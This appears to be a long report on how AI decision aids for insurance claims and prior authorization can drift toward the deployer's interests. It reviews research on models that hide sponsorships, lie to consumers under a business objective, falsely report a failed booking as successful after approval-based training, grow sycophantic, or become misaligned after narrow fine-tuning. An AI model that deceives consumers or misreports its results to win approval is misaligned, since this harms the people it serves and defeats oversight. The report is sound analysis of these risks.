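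The finding about commissions is more convincing. Raising the website's commission from 1% to 20% changed GPT-3.5's rate by at most 7 points, while raising the traveller's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by about 80. Much of the wealth effect is unsurprising, because someone with $500 can't buy a $1,200 ticket, but the rate still rose by about 20 points between $5,000 and $200,000. Arbitrators who depend on fees have a reason to care how much a customer is worth to them, but this model hardly responded to how much the company stood to earn, even though it followed the request to favour sponsors.

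### Three silent errors

When Maier and colleagues first rebuilt the experiment from its published description, they made three mistakes that changed the results by tens of points without causing any visible failure.

The judge's answer was limited to 64 tokens, which are short pieces of text. A judge that reasons before answering used up all 64 and returned nothing, so the program recorded every reply as "unclear" and reported a sponsored rate of 4.7% instead of about 65%. Some of the tested models also put their answers in a field meant for reasoning, so the program saved empty replies for them.

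The third mistake was to let the judge read the model's private reasoning. The judge found the word "sponsoring" there and counted the sponsorship as disclosed to the traveller, which produced a concealment rate of 3%. In the corrected results, the ten models concealed the sponsorship in 72% of the replies that mentioned the sponsored flight.

All three mistakes made the models look fairer than they were. An auditor who made them could have approved a biased decision aid, and the reassuring result would have given nobody a reason to check the code.

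### Why a policyholder can't ask for a table

The replication also tested how travellers could protect themselves. When the traveller asked for a neutral comparison table of all the flights, and then for the cheapest acceptable flight, the rate of sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% in the ten downloadable models and from 53% to zero in the two OpenAI models.

The table itself may have contributed little to the reduction, because the request also told the model how to choose. Asking for the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule, without a table, reduced the rate to 2.4%. Asking the model to act as an independent travel adviser was much less effective and left the rate at 20%.

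A policyholder usually can't make such a request, because the insurer's staff use the aid and the policyholder's letter is only a document in the file. If the policyholder used the letter to tell the model how to decide, this would look like prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document. Vendors try to make their models ignore such instructions.

Even a policyholder who can talk to the model can't give it an instruction as clear as "pick the cheapest". Asking it to apply the policy fairly is closer to the request for an independent adviser, because the model has to work out what is fair. The policyholder also can't see how another insurer's software would have decided the claim, whereas a traveller can check prices on another website.

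### Refunds and claims against the deployer

Companies have begun to let AI make offers to dissatisfied customers. *When AI Decides*, by Chunhua Wu, Lu Fang and colleagues, describes a field experiment with nearly a million customers of an e-commerce platform. Some of them could accept an AI-generated partial refund and keep the product.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tests how models behave when the company would rather not pay. Its benchmark, KnownLieBench, has 112 cases from eight areas, including retail refunds, billing disputes and health-insurance claims. A written rule settles each case, and it favours the consumer in 64 of them.

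The researchers first asked each model a neutral question about what the consumer was entitled to, and scored only the cases it got right, because a model that wrongly refuses a refund may simply have misunderstood the policy. They then gave the model a private business objective that favoured refusal, without telling it to lie, and had it deal with a simulated consumer. In another version, they instructed it to deny the entitlement and give a false explanation.

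With the objective alone, the 18 models lied in about 24% of the scored conversations on average, compared with 69% when the prompt told them to. The average hides enormous differences. The ranges below cover consumers who began with low, medium and high trust in the model:

| Model | Business objective only | Told to lie |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0–2% | 0–2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9–16% | 86–88% |
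| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52–54% | 86–87% |

A forcefully worded business objective can come close to an order, so the two are not completely separate. Still, some models refused to lie even when directly instructed to, which shows that a vendor can build a model that resists this pressure.

The consumer's trust hardly affected how often the models lied, but lies worked more often on trusting consumers. Among the models that lied often, 58% of lies succeeded against trusting consumers and 18% against suspicious ones. The consumers were simulated, so these figures may not apply to people. But people making their first insurance claim have little experience that would make them suspicious.

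Consumers can also pressure a model into favouring them. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) found that very aggressive customers could push service agents into accommodating them too much, and that agents often failed to take the initiative with passive customers. A claims chatbot might therefore treat persistent policyholders better than those who accept the first answer.

### An instruction to make money

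A system prompt can influence decisions without mentioning claims or sponsors. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) told eight models that their primary objective was to maximise a company's profitability. The prompt also warned them against both raising false alarms and missing serious risks. The models then read an internal report with an ambiguous warning sign, such as a rise in workplace accidents that the safety coordinator played down.

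With the profit objective, the models dismissed the risk 6.8 percentage points more often and recommended telling the board less often, in 60.5% of trials rather than 74.4%. The effect on dismissals was close to zero in three models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, and above 15 points in two others. The study did not test insurance claims, but an aid with a similar objective might refer fewer doubtful claim refusals to a human reviewer.

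### Is this only obedience?

An AI aid that obeys its deployer will drift if the deployer's instructions gradually change, for example if an insurer makes its prompt a little stricter every few months. A vendor could object that most of these models simply did what the deployer told them, and that obedience isn't drift. That is true of a single unchanging prompt, which would produce a constant slant.

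Whether following instructions excuses a model's slant depends on what the deployer owes the other side. It does when the model openly works for one party. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) tests models on this kind of loyalty. In one example, a model selling a used car for the car's owner fails if it reveals the lowest price the owner would accept.

The objection fails in arbitration because a company may not instruct a neutral arbitrator to favour it, and the same rule applies if it gives that instruction to software instead.

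An insurer that uses an aid to decide claims against itself can tell the aid to apply an exclusion or ask for receipts where the policy allows this. Telling the aid to refuse valid claims doesn't remove the insurer's duty to pay them, and the insurer shouldn't have the aid mislead people. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes a task in which a company tells its agent never to say that a refund was denied, but to say that the request is with the finance department. A model that obeys fails the task because nobody has sent the request there.

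Obedience doesn't explain all the results either. In another of Wu and colleagues' experiments, the prompt asked models to promote two payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high cost, when this was necessary for the user's benefit. The users were short of rent, for example, or had gambled away their savings. All ten models tested except Claude 4.5 Opus suggested the lenders in at least 60% of replies. In the replication, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o suggested them in all 200 trials. Maier and colleagues counted any mention of the lenders or of payday loans, even a warning, and checked only 30 replies by hand, so the true rate may be somewhat lower. But an expensive loan will rarely benefit someone who has just gambled away their savings, so many of these replies went beyond what the prompt asked for.

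So also argues that the profit experiment shows more than obedience, because an equally forceful instruction to put safety first had almost no effect. A model that was only following instructions should have become more cautious. This argument is weaker, because a model that already tries to put safety first may not change when told to do so. Phrases as mild as "sound business judgment" shifted the models' decisions almost as much as the profit objective did, so the cause may be business language in general.

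Models also differ in how readily they follow a deployer's instructions, and a deployer can choose among them. The booking website could have nearly tripled its sponsored recommendations by switching from Claude 4.5 Opus to Grok 4.1 Fast with the same prompt, and an auditor who read only the prompt would not have noticed the change.

### Rules for deployers

The companies that develop language models decide whose instructions come first. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) describes an early version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. In that version, models were to obey the platform first, then the developer building a product on it, and then the user. OpenAI reorganised the document in October 2026, but under the new version models should still usually rely on instructions to judge what people want, within limits that OpenAI sets.

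An AI agent can follow a user's instructions and still be disloyal to the user. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* gives the example of a shopping agent that buys from a more expensive seller because its company has a deal with that seller. The price is still below the buyer's limit, so the agent has been helpful, but it has also acted on a conflict of interest.

Greenwood's *Loyal Agent Evals* (2026) notes that AI companies' consumer terms generally don't accept a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to put the client's interests first. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* (2026) says no law yet requires developers and deployers to disclose their conflicts of interest. It recommends a duty of loyalty for those whose agents deal with consumers, especially in areas such as finance and health care.

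Such a duty would help a traveller using a booking website. It might do nothing for a policyholder if the law defined it as loyalty to the user, who is often the insurer's employee. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that the law on human agents also considers third parties, who need to know whom an agent works for to decide whether to do business with that person. A policyholder with a disputed claim no longer has that choice.

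## Training on the customer's decisions and approval

An insurer's habits can shape an AI decision aid through training without anyone writing an instruction, as they would have to do to change a system prompt. The aid may copy the insurer's past decisions or learn which drafts the staff like. Staff may correct only the decisions that go against the insurer, and managers may keep whichever trained version gives the best business results.

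### Copying past decisions

Suppose half of all claims deserve to succeed, and an insurer's staff wrongly refuse one in ten of those. Out of 100 claims, they grant 45 and refuse 55, including 5 that should have been granted. A model that imitates them perfectly will also grant 45%. It will match the staff's decisions every time but be correct only 95% of the time, and all its mistakes will favour the insurer.

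The model can copy these mistakes only if they follow a pattern it can find in the files. For example, the staff may have refused good claims whenever the policyholder had lost the receipt. If their mistakes were random, each good claim they refused would look like nine others they granted. A model that always picks the likelier decision would grant all ten and be right about every claim. But it would score only 95% against the records, so an insurer that tests models against its own records would prefer a biased model that copied the staff's mistakes.

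A model that picks the decision staff are more likely to make can worsen a bias in close cases. If staff refuse 53% of the claims that could reasonably go either way, and the model can't distinguish between these claims, it will refuse all of them.

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, demonstrated this with an image-recognition network. They briefly showed 50 people groups of 12 faces and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but people chose "sad" 53% of the time, a bias of 3 percentage points. After training on their 5,000 answers, the network chose "sad" 65% of the time. Glickman and Sharot then repeated the training with other labels:

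| Labels used for training | Bias in the labels | Network's accuracy | Network's bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 0 points | 96% | 1 point |
| Correct answers, 3% switched to "sad" | 3 points | 94% | 3 points |
| People's answers | 3 points | 66% | 15 points |
| Random answers, slightly more "sad" | 3 points | 50% | 50 points |

The people were right 63% of the time, so the network was slightly more accurate but much more biased. About 54% of the people's mistakes were toward "sad", compared with about 72% of the network's. An insurer could likewise see accuracy improve after fine-tuning and not notice that a larger share of the remaining mistakes favour one side. A language model might amplify the bias less, because it often samples its answers instead of always giving the most likely one.

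No published experiment seems to have fine-tuned a language model on one side's legal or claims decisions and then measured whether it favoured that side. In the closest work, *Claim Automation using Large Language Model*, Mo, Quan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small open model on data from about two million car-warranty claims. The model reads the customer's complaint and the mechanic's diagnosis, then writes the repair. About 80% of its answers were nearly identical to the repair in the company's records.

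This model doesn't decide whether to grant a claim, so the results don't measure slant. But the evaluation assumes the records are correct, as the insurer does in the example. If the mechanics regularly replaced parts that were still good, a model that did the same would get a perfect score.

*The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025) shows that a model can learn patterns specific to one decision-maker. The study used 18,937 French appeal court rulings on which parent a child should live with. It compared models trained on a single judge's rulings with a general model trained on the rulings of many judges. The best single-judge models reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that counts both misses and false alarms) of 92.85%. The general model reached 82.63%, although it had at least 20 times as much data. The single-judge models did not generalize to other judges.

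Some of the difference may come from the cases, because judges in different places hear cases from different families. French law also gives judges unusual freedom in custody disputes, while the terms of an insurance policy often determine the outcome of a claim. Still, a model trained on one insurer's decisions will probably learn some of that insurer's habits along with the policy terms.

### Training on staff approval

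Preference training can introduce a bias even if the old decisions were sound. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common form of preference training, uses a reward model that scores answers by how much raters are likely to approve of them. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when RLHF makes a model more sycophantic.

In the simplest case, staff like all refusals equally and all grants equally. It then follows from the analysis that, for a given claim,

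new odds of refusal = old odds of refusal × (*P* / (1 − *P*))ᵝ

where *P* is the probability that staff prefer a refusal when they compare it with a grant, and β is how strongly the training pushes toward high scores.

Suppose a model refuses a certain kind of good claim 20% of the time, which is odds of 0.25. If staff prefer the refusal in 60% of comparisons and β is 1, the odds rise to 0.375, and the model refuses 27% of these claims. If β is 2, it refuses 36%. If staff prefer the refusal in only 40% of comparisons and β is 1, the rate falls to 14%. Training changes the rate little when the model is already almost certain. For example, with a 60% preference and a β of 1, a refusal rate of 1% would rise only to about 1.5%.

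Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on questions in which the user stated a false belief. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On 30 to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. When they generated several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others. Preference training can therefore increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on what the raters reward.

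Some researchers suspect that sycophancy grows most when the same person asks the question and rates the answer, because that person may favor an answer that repeats their own mistaken belief. A claims handler who rates drafts on their own cases is in this position, but nobody seems to have tested the idea on claims.

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering (*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?*, 2026). Shapira and colleagues cite public accounts that attribute such setbacks to training that gave too much weight to short-term approval.

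Approval isn't the only source of sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. Even the base models shifted their answers toward a claim in the prompt, and a professor's claim moved them more than an unreliable person's. The base models largely kept their answers when the user simply objected, but all the later versions changed their answers more often, including those that had learned from example answers but had not yet had preference training.

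When the objection named a different answer, most of the later versions gave up firmly held answers nearly as often as loosely held ones. If a decision aid behaves the same way, a handler's objection could overturn a clear grant almost as easily as a doubtful one.

### Learning whom to please

In an earlier experiment, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models repeatedly on users' approval. Another language model played the users and gave a thumbs up or down. In one task, a user wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and disliked hearing about it. After a few rounds of training, the model began to say that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk the user out of the trip.

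In Williams and colleagues' therapy task, only 2% of users rewarded harmful advice. The model learned to recognise those users and gave harmful advice only to them. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the change in their models. A claims aid could similarly learn to please the few handlers who reward unfair refusals while treating other handlers' cases properly. An auditor who tested it as an ordinary user might find nothing wrong.

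The remedies tested worked only partly. Adding safety examples had little effect, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the data often helped more, but in the booking task this led the model to steer users away from booking instead of lying to them.

Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment shows what this kind of training can do but not how often it does so. Shapira and colleagues' later analysis helps explain why it happens: training strengthens any behaviour that earns approval, including behaviour nobody intended to encourage.

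### Corrections in one direction

Suppose the insurer puts the perfect imitator to work and regularly retrains it on its own decisions, including any changes the staff have made. The staff check grants, because these cost money, and wrongly overturn one in ten before each retraining. They leave refusals alone. If each new version copies the corrected decisions perfectly, this is what happens:

| Version | Claims it grants | Correct on the merits | Decisions staff overturn |
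|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45% | 95% | 4.5% |
| Second | 40.5% | 90.5% | 4.1% |
| Third | 36.5% | 86.5% | 3.6% |

Every version scores 100% against the records used to train it. The staff also overturn fewer decisions with each version, because fewer grants are left to overturn. A manager who judges the aid by how often staff overturn its decisions would think it was improving.

This is drift, because a policyholders' association using the same aid would correct the refusals instead, and the two versions would differ more with each retraining. But a swapped-party test of the finished aid might miss the drift, because the aid would refuse these claims whoever was paying.

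The decline continues only if staff keep finding new grants to overturn. If they object to only one kind of claim, such as those without receipts, the second version will already refuse these, and the rate will stay at 40.5%. But if they always overturn the tenth of grants that look weakest, perhaps to meet a savings target, they will overturn another tenth of each new version's grants, and the rate will keep falling.

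The staff's own standards may also shift. In a later stage of Glickman and Sharot's experiment, new participants judged each group of faces, then saw the biased network's answer. They had chosen "sad" 49.9% of the time before working with the network. By the last round with it, they chose "sad" 61% of the time in their initial judgments. If claims handlers adapt to a biased aid in this way, their corrections will become more biased too. Glickman and Sharot did not retrain the network on the new answers, so the experiment doesn't show how much the bias would grow if an aid were repeatedly retrained on its users' judgments.

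### What would stop the loop

An obvious remedy is to have reviewers correct wrongful refusals as well. Let *v* be the share of good claims that the aid grants, *a* the share of those grants that staff wrongly overturn, and *b* the share of the aid's wrongful refusals that reviewers reverse. After retraining,

new *v* = *v*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *v*)

and over many rounds *v* settles at *b* / (*a* + *b*). If *a* and *b* are both 10%, the aid ends up granting only half of the good claims. Equal rates don't balance at the start because the aid grants nine good claims for every one it wrongly refuses. To keep *v* at 90%, reviewers would have to catch 90% of the wrongful refusals.

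Reviewing the staff's corrections too would be easier. Out of 100 claims, there would then be 9.5 wrongful refusals, 5 by the aid and 4.5 by the staff. Reviewers would need to reverse only 4.5 of these, just under half, before each retraining.

The insurer could also keep staff corrections out of the training data until someone else has confirmed them. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) describes a working system for checking AI business agents. An AI judge and a human reviewer label a conversation independently, so the judge's answer can't influence the human's. If they disagree, a stronger reviewer decides, and top annotators audit a sample of those decisions. These checks would be less useful in a claims department if all the reviewers had the same savings target.

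*Learning from Disagreement* (2026), which proposes training medical AI on the cases where clinicians overrule it, warns of "suppression bias". If clinicians keep rejecting correct recommendations because they are difficult, the AI stops making them. A claims aid could similarly stop granting valid claims that take a lot of work to verify. The paper proposes estimating each clinician's capability along with their preferences. That would help with an inexperienced handler, but not with a capable one who has a reason to refuse.

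Some one-sided mistakes come from habit, and feedback can reduce them. People who look for something rare tend to miss it when it appears. In a field experiment with image-labelling contests, *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that people missed fewer rare cases when they got feedback on a balanced mix of images. After a statistical adjustment, the labels also produced an AI that detected rare cases better. An insurer whose staff see mostly weak claims could mix in some it knows are valid and tell staff when they get one wrong.

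### Training for business results

A company can also train a model directly on what sells. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) did this with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, which wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. The models wrote competing texts about each of 1,024 products, candidates or news stories. Twenty simulated audience members each chose the text they preferred, and the researchers trained the model on the winner. In one version, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

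They then used GPT-4o to check texts about new products, candidates and stories for problems. These are the shares of texts with a problem before and after training with comments:

| Problem | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading product claims | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Election disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

In one example, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, though the product description didn't mention silicone. Nobody had rewarded the model for making things up, and it had instructions to be truthful.

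Most of the increases are small, and Llama's social media posts became more accurate. The main comparison is with untrained models, so fine-tuning itself might explain part of the change. The study's abstract also makes the trade-off look neater than it was by pairing a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing. The two figures come from different training methods, and the "sales" are wins in head-to-head comparisons. These wins seem to carry over to people, who preferred the trained Llama's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%).

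An insurer doesn't need to train on business results for them to influence its aid. It can simply compare several trained versions and keep the cheapest. Suppose a good claim is worth $2,000 and an appeal costs the insurer another $1,000 on top of paying the claim. If a share *x* of wrongly refused policyholders appeal, and all of them succeed, each wrongful refusal saves the insurer on average

$2,000 − $3,000 × *x*

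The version with more wrongful refusals will therefore look cheaper unless more than two-thirds of these people appeal. Lawsuits, fines and lost customers would add to its cost, but they may come too late to count in a comparison that lasts a few months.

### When narrow training changes other behaviour

Fine-tuning a model on one task can change how it behaves in others. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the answers contained security flaws without mentioning them. On a set of unrelated questions, the model then gave harmful or hostile answers 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model never gave such answers to these questions. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate after fine-tuning was about 50%.

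Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for flaws, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore think the model responds to the apparent intention behind the examples. They cite later studies that found similar effects from harmful legal, medical and financial advice.

A wrongful refusal that looks like an honest decision somewhat resembles code that hides its flaws. But an insurer's records would probably contain far fewer bad examples than these training sets. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, varied the share of harmful medical advice in the training data of two small models, and harmful advice changed their behaviour far more than correct advice did. Kaplan also cites another researcher's claim that a harmful share below 7.5%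 has no visible effect on a model's answers. In the example of the perfect imitator, only 5% of the records are wrong. Training on all the records probably wouldn't make the aid dishonest in general, but it could still teach it to make the same wrongful refusals.

Kaplan's results also show how a test could miss a change. One of the models could reason before answering. When it did, it showed no detectable change until more than three-quarters of the training advice was harmful, but with reasoning off, its behaviour shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. A deployer that turns reasoning off to save money could therefore get different decisions from those an auditor saw with reasoning on.

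Removing suspicious examples may not be enough to keep out bias when an aid learns from text that an earlier version wrote. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers had a misaligned model generate sequences of numbers and removed any with known negative associations, such as 666. Training another model on the remaining numbers could still make it misaligned. Nobody seems to have shown the same effect for claims decisions, where the bias might be much weaker.

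### When training reduces bias

The same training methods can reduce bias if the examples are sound. Glickman and Sharot's network was almost unbiased when it learned from correct answers. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) found that fine-tuning on bar exam questions gradually reduced language models' preference for certain answer letters on multiple-choice law questions.

*Can Large Language Models Predict the Outcome of Judicial Decisions?* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on court judgments raised a small model's average score from 3.01 to 7.13, with gains in consistency and faithfulness. This is weaker evidence because another language model did the scoring and many of the criteria concern how well the text reads. An insurer might get similar benefits by training its aid on decisions that independent reviewers have checked. Pooling records from many insurers would dilute each insurer's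 particular habits but not those they share.

A developer can also change the training method. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a model agrees with a false belief. In the simple example with refusals, a penalty of the right size would exactly cancel the staff's preference. The model would still refuse 20% of those good claims, because the penalty only prevents the bias from growing. The developer would also need a reliable way to recognise wrongful refusals during training.

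Preventing a model from learning an unwanted tendency may be easier than removing it later. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a pattern of internal activity behind the broad misalignment that Betley and colleagues had found. Blocking this pattern throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but editing the model afterwards left the tendency in place. A habit of refusing claims that lack receipts may not have such a distinct internal pattern, so correcting the records before training on them is probably safer.

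## What is known about systems in use

Insurers and government agencies were using decision aids long before language models, and a few of these systems have led to lawsuits, settlements or newspaper investigations. Those few aren't a fair sample, because an aid that works well rarely attracts a reporter or a regulator. None of the evidence comes from a completed trial, and nobody seems to have published a swapped-party test of any of these systems.

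| System | Who paid | What someone could adjust | Strongest source | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus | Allstate, an insurer | The past claims that set its values | Settlement with regulators | Yearly checks ended in 2015 |
| EviCore's algorithm | Health insurers | The score that triggers a review | Journalism based on former employees | EviCore's owner defends its use |
| WISeR vendors' software | Medicare | Little is public | Official records | Running, but funding is uncertain |
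| nH Predict | UnitedHealth, which owns the developer | How closely staff must follow the forecast | Journalism and allegations in a lawsuit | Lawsuit still before trial |
| Practice Fusion's alerts | An opioid maker | When an alert appears | The vendor's admission in a settlement | Settled in 2020 |
| Detention-risk tool | The US immigration agency | Which recommendations are possible | The agency's own confirmation | New York lawsuit settled |

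### Colossus and the choice of past claims

An insurer can influence a decision aid by choosing which past decisions go into it. This was a central issue with Colossus, which Allstate used to guide its offers to people injured in car accidents.

The Chicago Tribune's *Former Allstate claims manager offers insight into computerized auto injury payouts* explains how insurers set up programs such as Colossus, drawing on a report that the former manager co-wrote for a consumer group. The insurer first holds a session where experienced claims staff use hypothetical claims to help set the program's values. Colossus has about 600 injury codes, each with a range of dollar settlement values. The insurer can later remove unusual settlements from the database.

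Suppose the database holds ten settlements for a certain neck injury, nine of $10,000 and one of $60,000, and the program offers the average, $15,000. If the insurer removes the largest settlement as an outlier, the offer falls to $10,000. The lower offer is more accurate if the $60,000 went to someone with an unusually bad injury. But if it went to the only person whose lawyer had forced the insurer to pay full value, the remaining settlements are all too low, and so is the offer based on them.

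Regulators from several states spent 18 months examining how Allstate used Colossus. They found "too much subjectivity" in the choice of earlier claims, according to ProgramBusiness. Claims Journal (2010) reports that Allstate then agreed to pay $10 million to 45 states and change some of its procedures. Allstate also agreed not to pay its claims staff extra for settling close to the software's figure. With such a bonus, staff would lose money by departing from a recommendation, even one they thought was wrong.

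A New York official called Allstate's program a "black box to regulators" but said that, after examining it, regulators found no "systemic or institutional underpayment of claims", PropertyCasualty360 (2010) reports. The settlement still required yearly examinations, and CLM reports that it remained in effect until the end of 2015.

The Consumer Federation of America (2014) objected that the settlement changed little. In a separate alert, the federation accused the regulators of ignoring evidence that Allstate had deliberately reduced payments to turn its claims department into a source of profit. It also complained that the agreement severely restricted who could see the examiners' findings. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell who is right. The regulators had better access to the files, but to rule out systematic underpayment they would need an independent estimate of what each injury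 was worth, and a difference of a few per cent would be easy to miss.

### EviCore's review threshold

American health insurers often require doctors to get permission before an expensive test or treatment, a procedure called prior authorization. Many insurers pay EviCore, a subsidiary of the insurer Cigna, to decide these requests. The news organisations ProPublica and the Capitol Forum investigated EviCore in 2024, using internal documents and interviews with former employees.

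EviCore's algorithm estimates how likely each request is to deserve approval. It can approve a request immediately but can't refuse one. Requests with lower scores go to nurses and doctors for review, and only a doctor can issue a refusal. According to five former employees, EviCore can change the score needed for immediate approval. Raising it from 75% to 95%, for example, would send a request with a score of 90% to review instead of approving it immediately.

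The effect on refusals is easy to calculate:

share of requests refused = share sent to review × share of reviewed requests refused

Suppose the algorithm sends 10% of 1,000 requests to review, and doctors refuse a quarter of those, or 25. If EviCore raises the threshold so that 20% go to review, and doctors still refuse a quarter, they will refuse 50. The refusal rate doubles from 2.5% to 5%, although the requests, the scores and the doctors' standards are the same.

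In practice the increase would probably be smaller, because the additional requests have higher scores. If doctors refuse only 10% of those, the total still rises by 40%, from 25 to 35.

A higher threshold sends more requests to reviewing doctors, which can only turn approvals into refusals. This wouldn't be unfair if reviewers never made mistakes, because the extra refusals would all be of requests that shouldn't have been approved. But reviewers do make mistakes. EviCore says the most common reason for a refusal is that the requesting doctor left out necessary information. A patient who needs a scan might therefore be approved under the lower threshold and refused under the higher one because the request was incomplete.

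An auditor who checked only the doctors' decisions could easily miss this, because each extra refusal might follow the guidelines and the algorithm would not have refused anyone.

### Who moved the threshold

One former employee told ProPublica that Aetna and Cigna had asked for "high touch" plans, which send more requests to review. Insurers could also ask EviCore to approve more requests when doctors or employers complained about too many refusals. If these accounts are right, two patients with identical files could get different answers because their insurers wanted different levels of scrutiny.

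Several former employees also said that when the algorithm wasn't saving clients enough to justify EviCore's contracts, the company sometimes adjusted it without telling the clients. This resembles the model of brokerage arbitrators, who lower their awards, unasked, to get more work. It is the most direct account of that motive in an AI vendor, but ProPublica doesn't name the former employees.

EviCore has two main kinds of contract. Under one, the insurer pays a flat rate for reviewing requests. Under the other, called a risk contract, EviCore takes over responsibility for paying for treatment and keeps some or all of what it saves. ProPublica gives the example of an insurer that spends $10 million a year on MRI scans. If EviCore holds spending below that, it can keep the difference. If refusals rose from 2.5% to 5% of requests and every scan cost the same, spending would fall by about $256,000,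 which EviCore would keep, less the cost of the extra reviews.

Cigna replied on EviCore's behalf that it uses algorithms "ONLY to accelerate approval of appropriate care" and to reduce paperwork. It said the teams that develop the algorithms and deal with clients work separately from the reviewers, and that EviCore doesn't interpret its guidelines differently for different clients. Aetna said it never automates refusals on medical grounds but did not directly answer the question about "high touch" plans, and Cigna didn't answer it either. Most of these replies are compatible with the former employees' account, because a reviewer can apply the same guidelines to every request without knowing why more requests are arriving.

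Dave Jones, a former California insurance commissioner, told ProPublica that moving the threshold didn't appear to break any rules. He was more troubled by contracts that reward EviCore for reducing payments, because the law requires an objective evaluation of each request.

Official findings about EviCore concern other problems. A 2018 Medicare audit found that its outdated cancer guidelines had contributed to inappropriate refusals for 30 patients. Connecticut later fined it $16,000 for more than 77 violations found in a review of 196 files.

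The published refusal rates are harder to interpret. Since 2021, EviCore has fully or partly refused almost 20% of requests in Arkansas, compared with about 7% for Medicare Advantage plans (private plans that replace ordinary Medicare) in 2022. But EviCore handles especially expensive and specialised procedures, so the two groups of requests are probably very different.

Refusals can also discourage people from asking. In a presentation to Vermont's Medicaid programme, EviCore reported that requests for cardiology scans had fallen by 38% in a little over a year. EviCore attributes such declines to doctors ordering fewer inappropriate tests, while doctors say they give up on legitimate ones because fighting the company takes too much effort. If the doctors are right, the refusal rate does not count many of the patients who went without care.

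### Medicare's payments for refusals

Traditional Medicare, the US government's health insurance mainly for older people, used to require prior authorization for only a few procedures. In January 2026 it began WISeR, a pilot in six states that covers 13 services, such as steroid injections in the spine, in which the government suspects fraud or waste. Six technology companies handle the requests. The rules that CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, published for applicants allow the companies' software to approve a request but require a clinician to review every refusal.

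Medicare pays its usual contractors for the cost of their reviews, but WISeR vendors receive a share of the money Medicare saves when they refuse a request or a claim. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, the payment for a refused request is based on the average amount Medicare spends on that service in the region, to which CMS applies a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for the vendor's accuracy and speed.

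The digital-rights group EFF, which sued for records of the programme, says vendors can receive as much as 20% of the savings, according to Courthouse News. At that rate, refusing a $10,000 procedure could earn the vendor up to $2,000, while approving it would earn nothing.

CMS has several safeguards against unjustified refusals. A vendor loses its payment if the patient or doctor wins an appeal. Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like. The vendor must pay for each new review but can be paid only once per patient for the same service. CMS also audits decisions and can withhold payments or remove a vendor from the programme.

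These rules discourage unjustified refusals when the doctor is likely to fight them. They offer less protection when the doctor gives up, since the vendor can then keep its payment unless an audit catches the mistake. The effectiveness of the required human review also depends on how much time the reviewers have. One doctor who joined EviCore in 2018 told ProPublica that the job required at least 15 decisions an hour.

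The direct penalty for poor quality seems small. Records obtained by EFF (2026) show that low scores reduce payments by only 5–10%. To offset a 10% reduction, a vendor would need about 11% more paid refusals (1 / 0.9 ≈ 1.11). This calculation leaves out the cost of reviews and the risk of losing the contract, which could matter much more than the reduction.

### What the first months of WISeR show

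The same records show that two vendors refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix Health, refused more than it approved. Hanson (2026) reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* that CMS wrote to Virtix in March about "denial patterns that raise questions".

A high refusal rate is partly to be expected, because CMS chose services that it thought doctors were overusing. The vendors also didn't all start by refusing as much as they could. Innovaccer, the vendor for Ohio, told CMS about a month before the launch that it would approve every request until its software was ready. A company interested only in refusals probably wouldn't have chosen this, although Innovaccer may have had no practical alternative.

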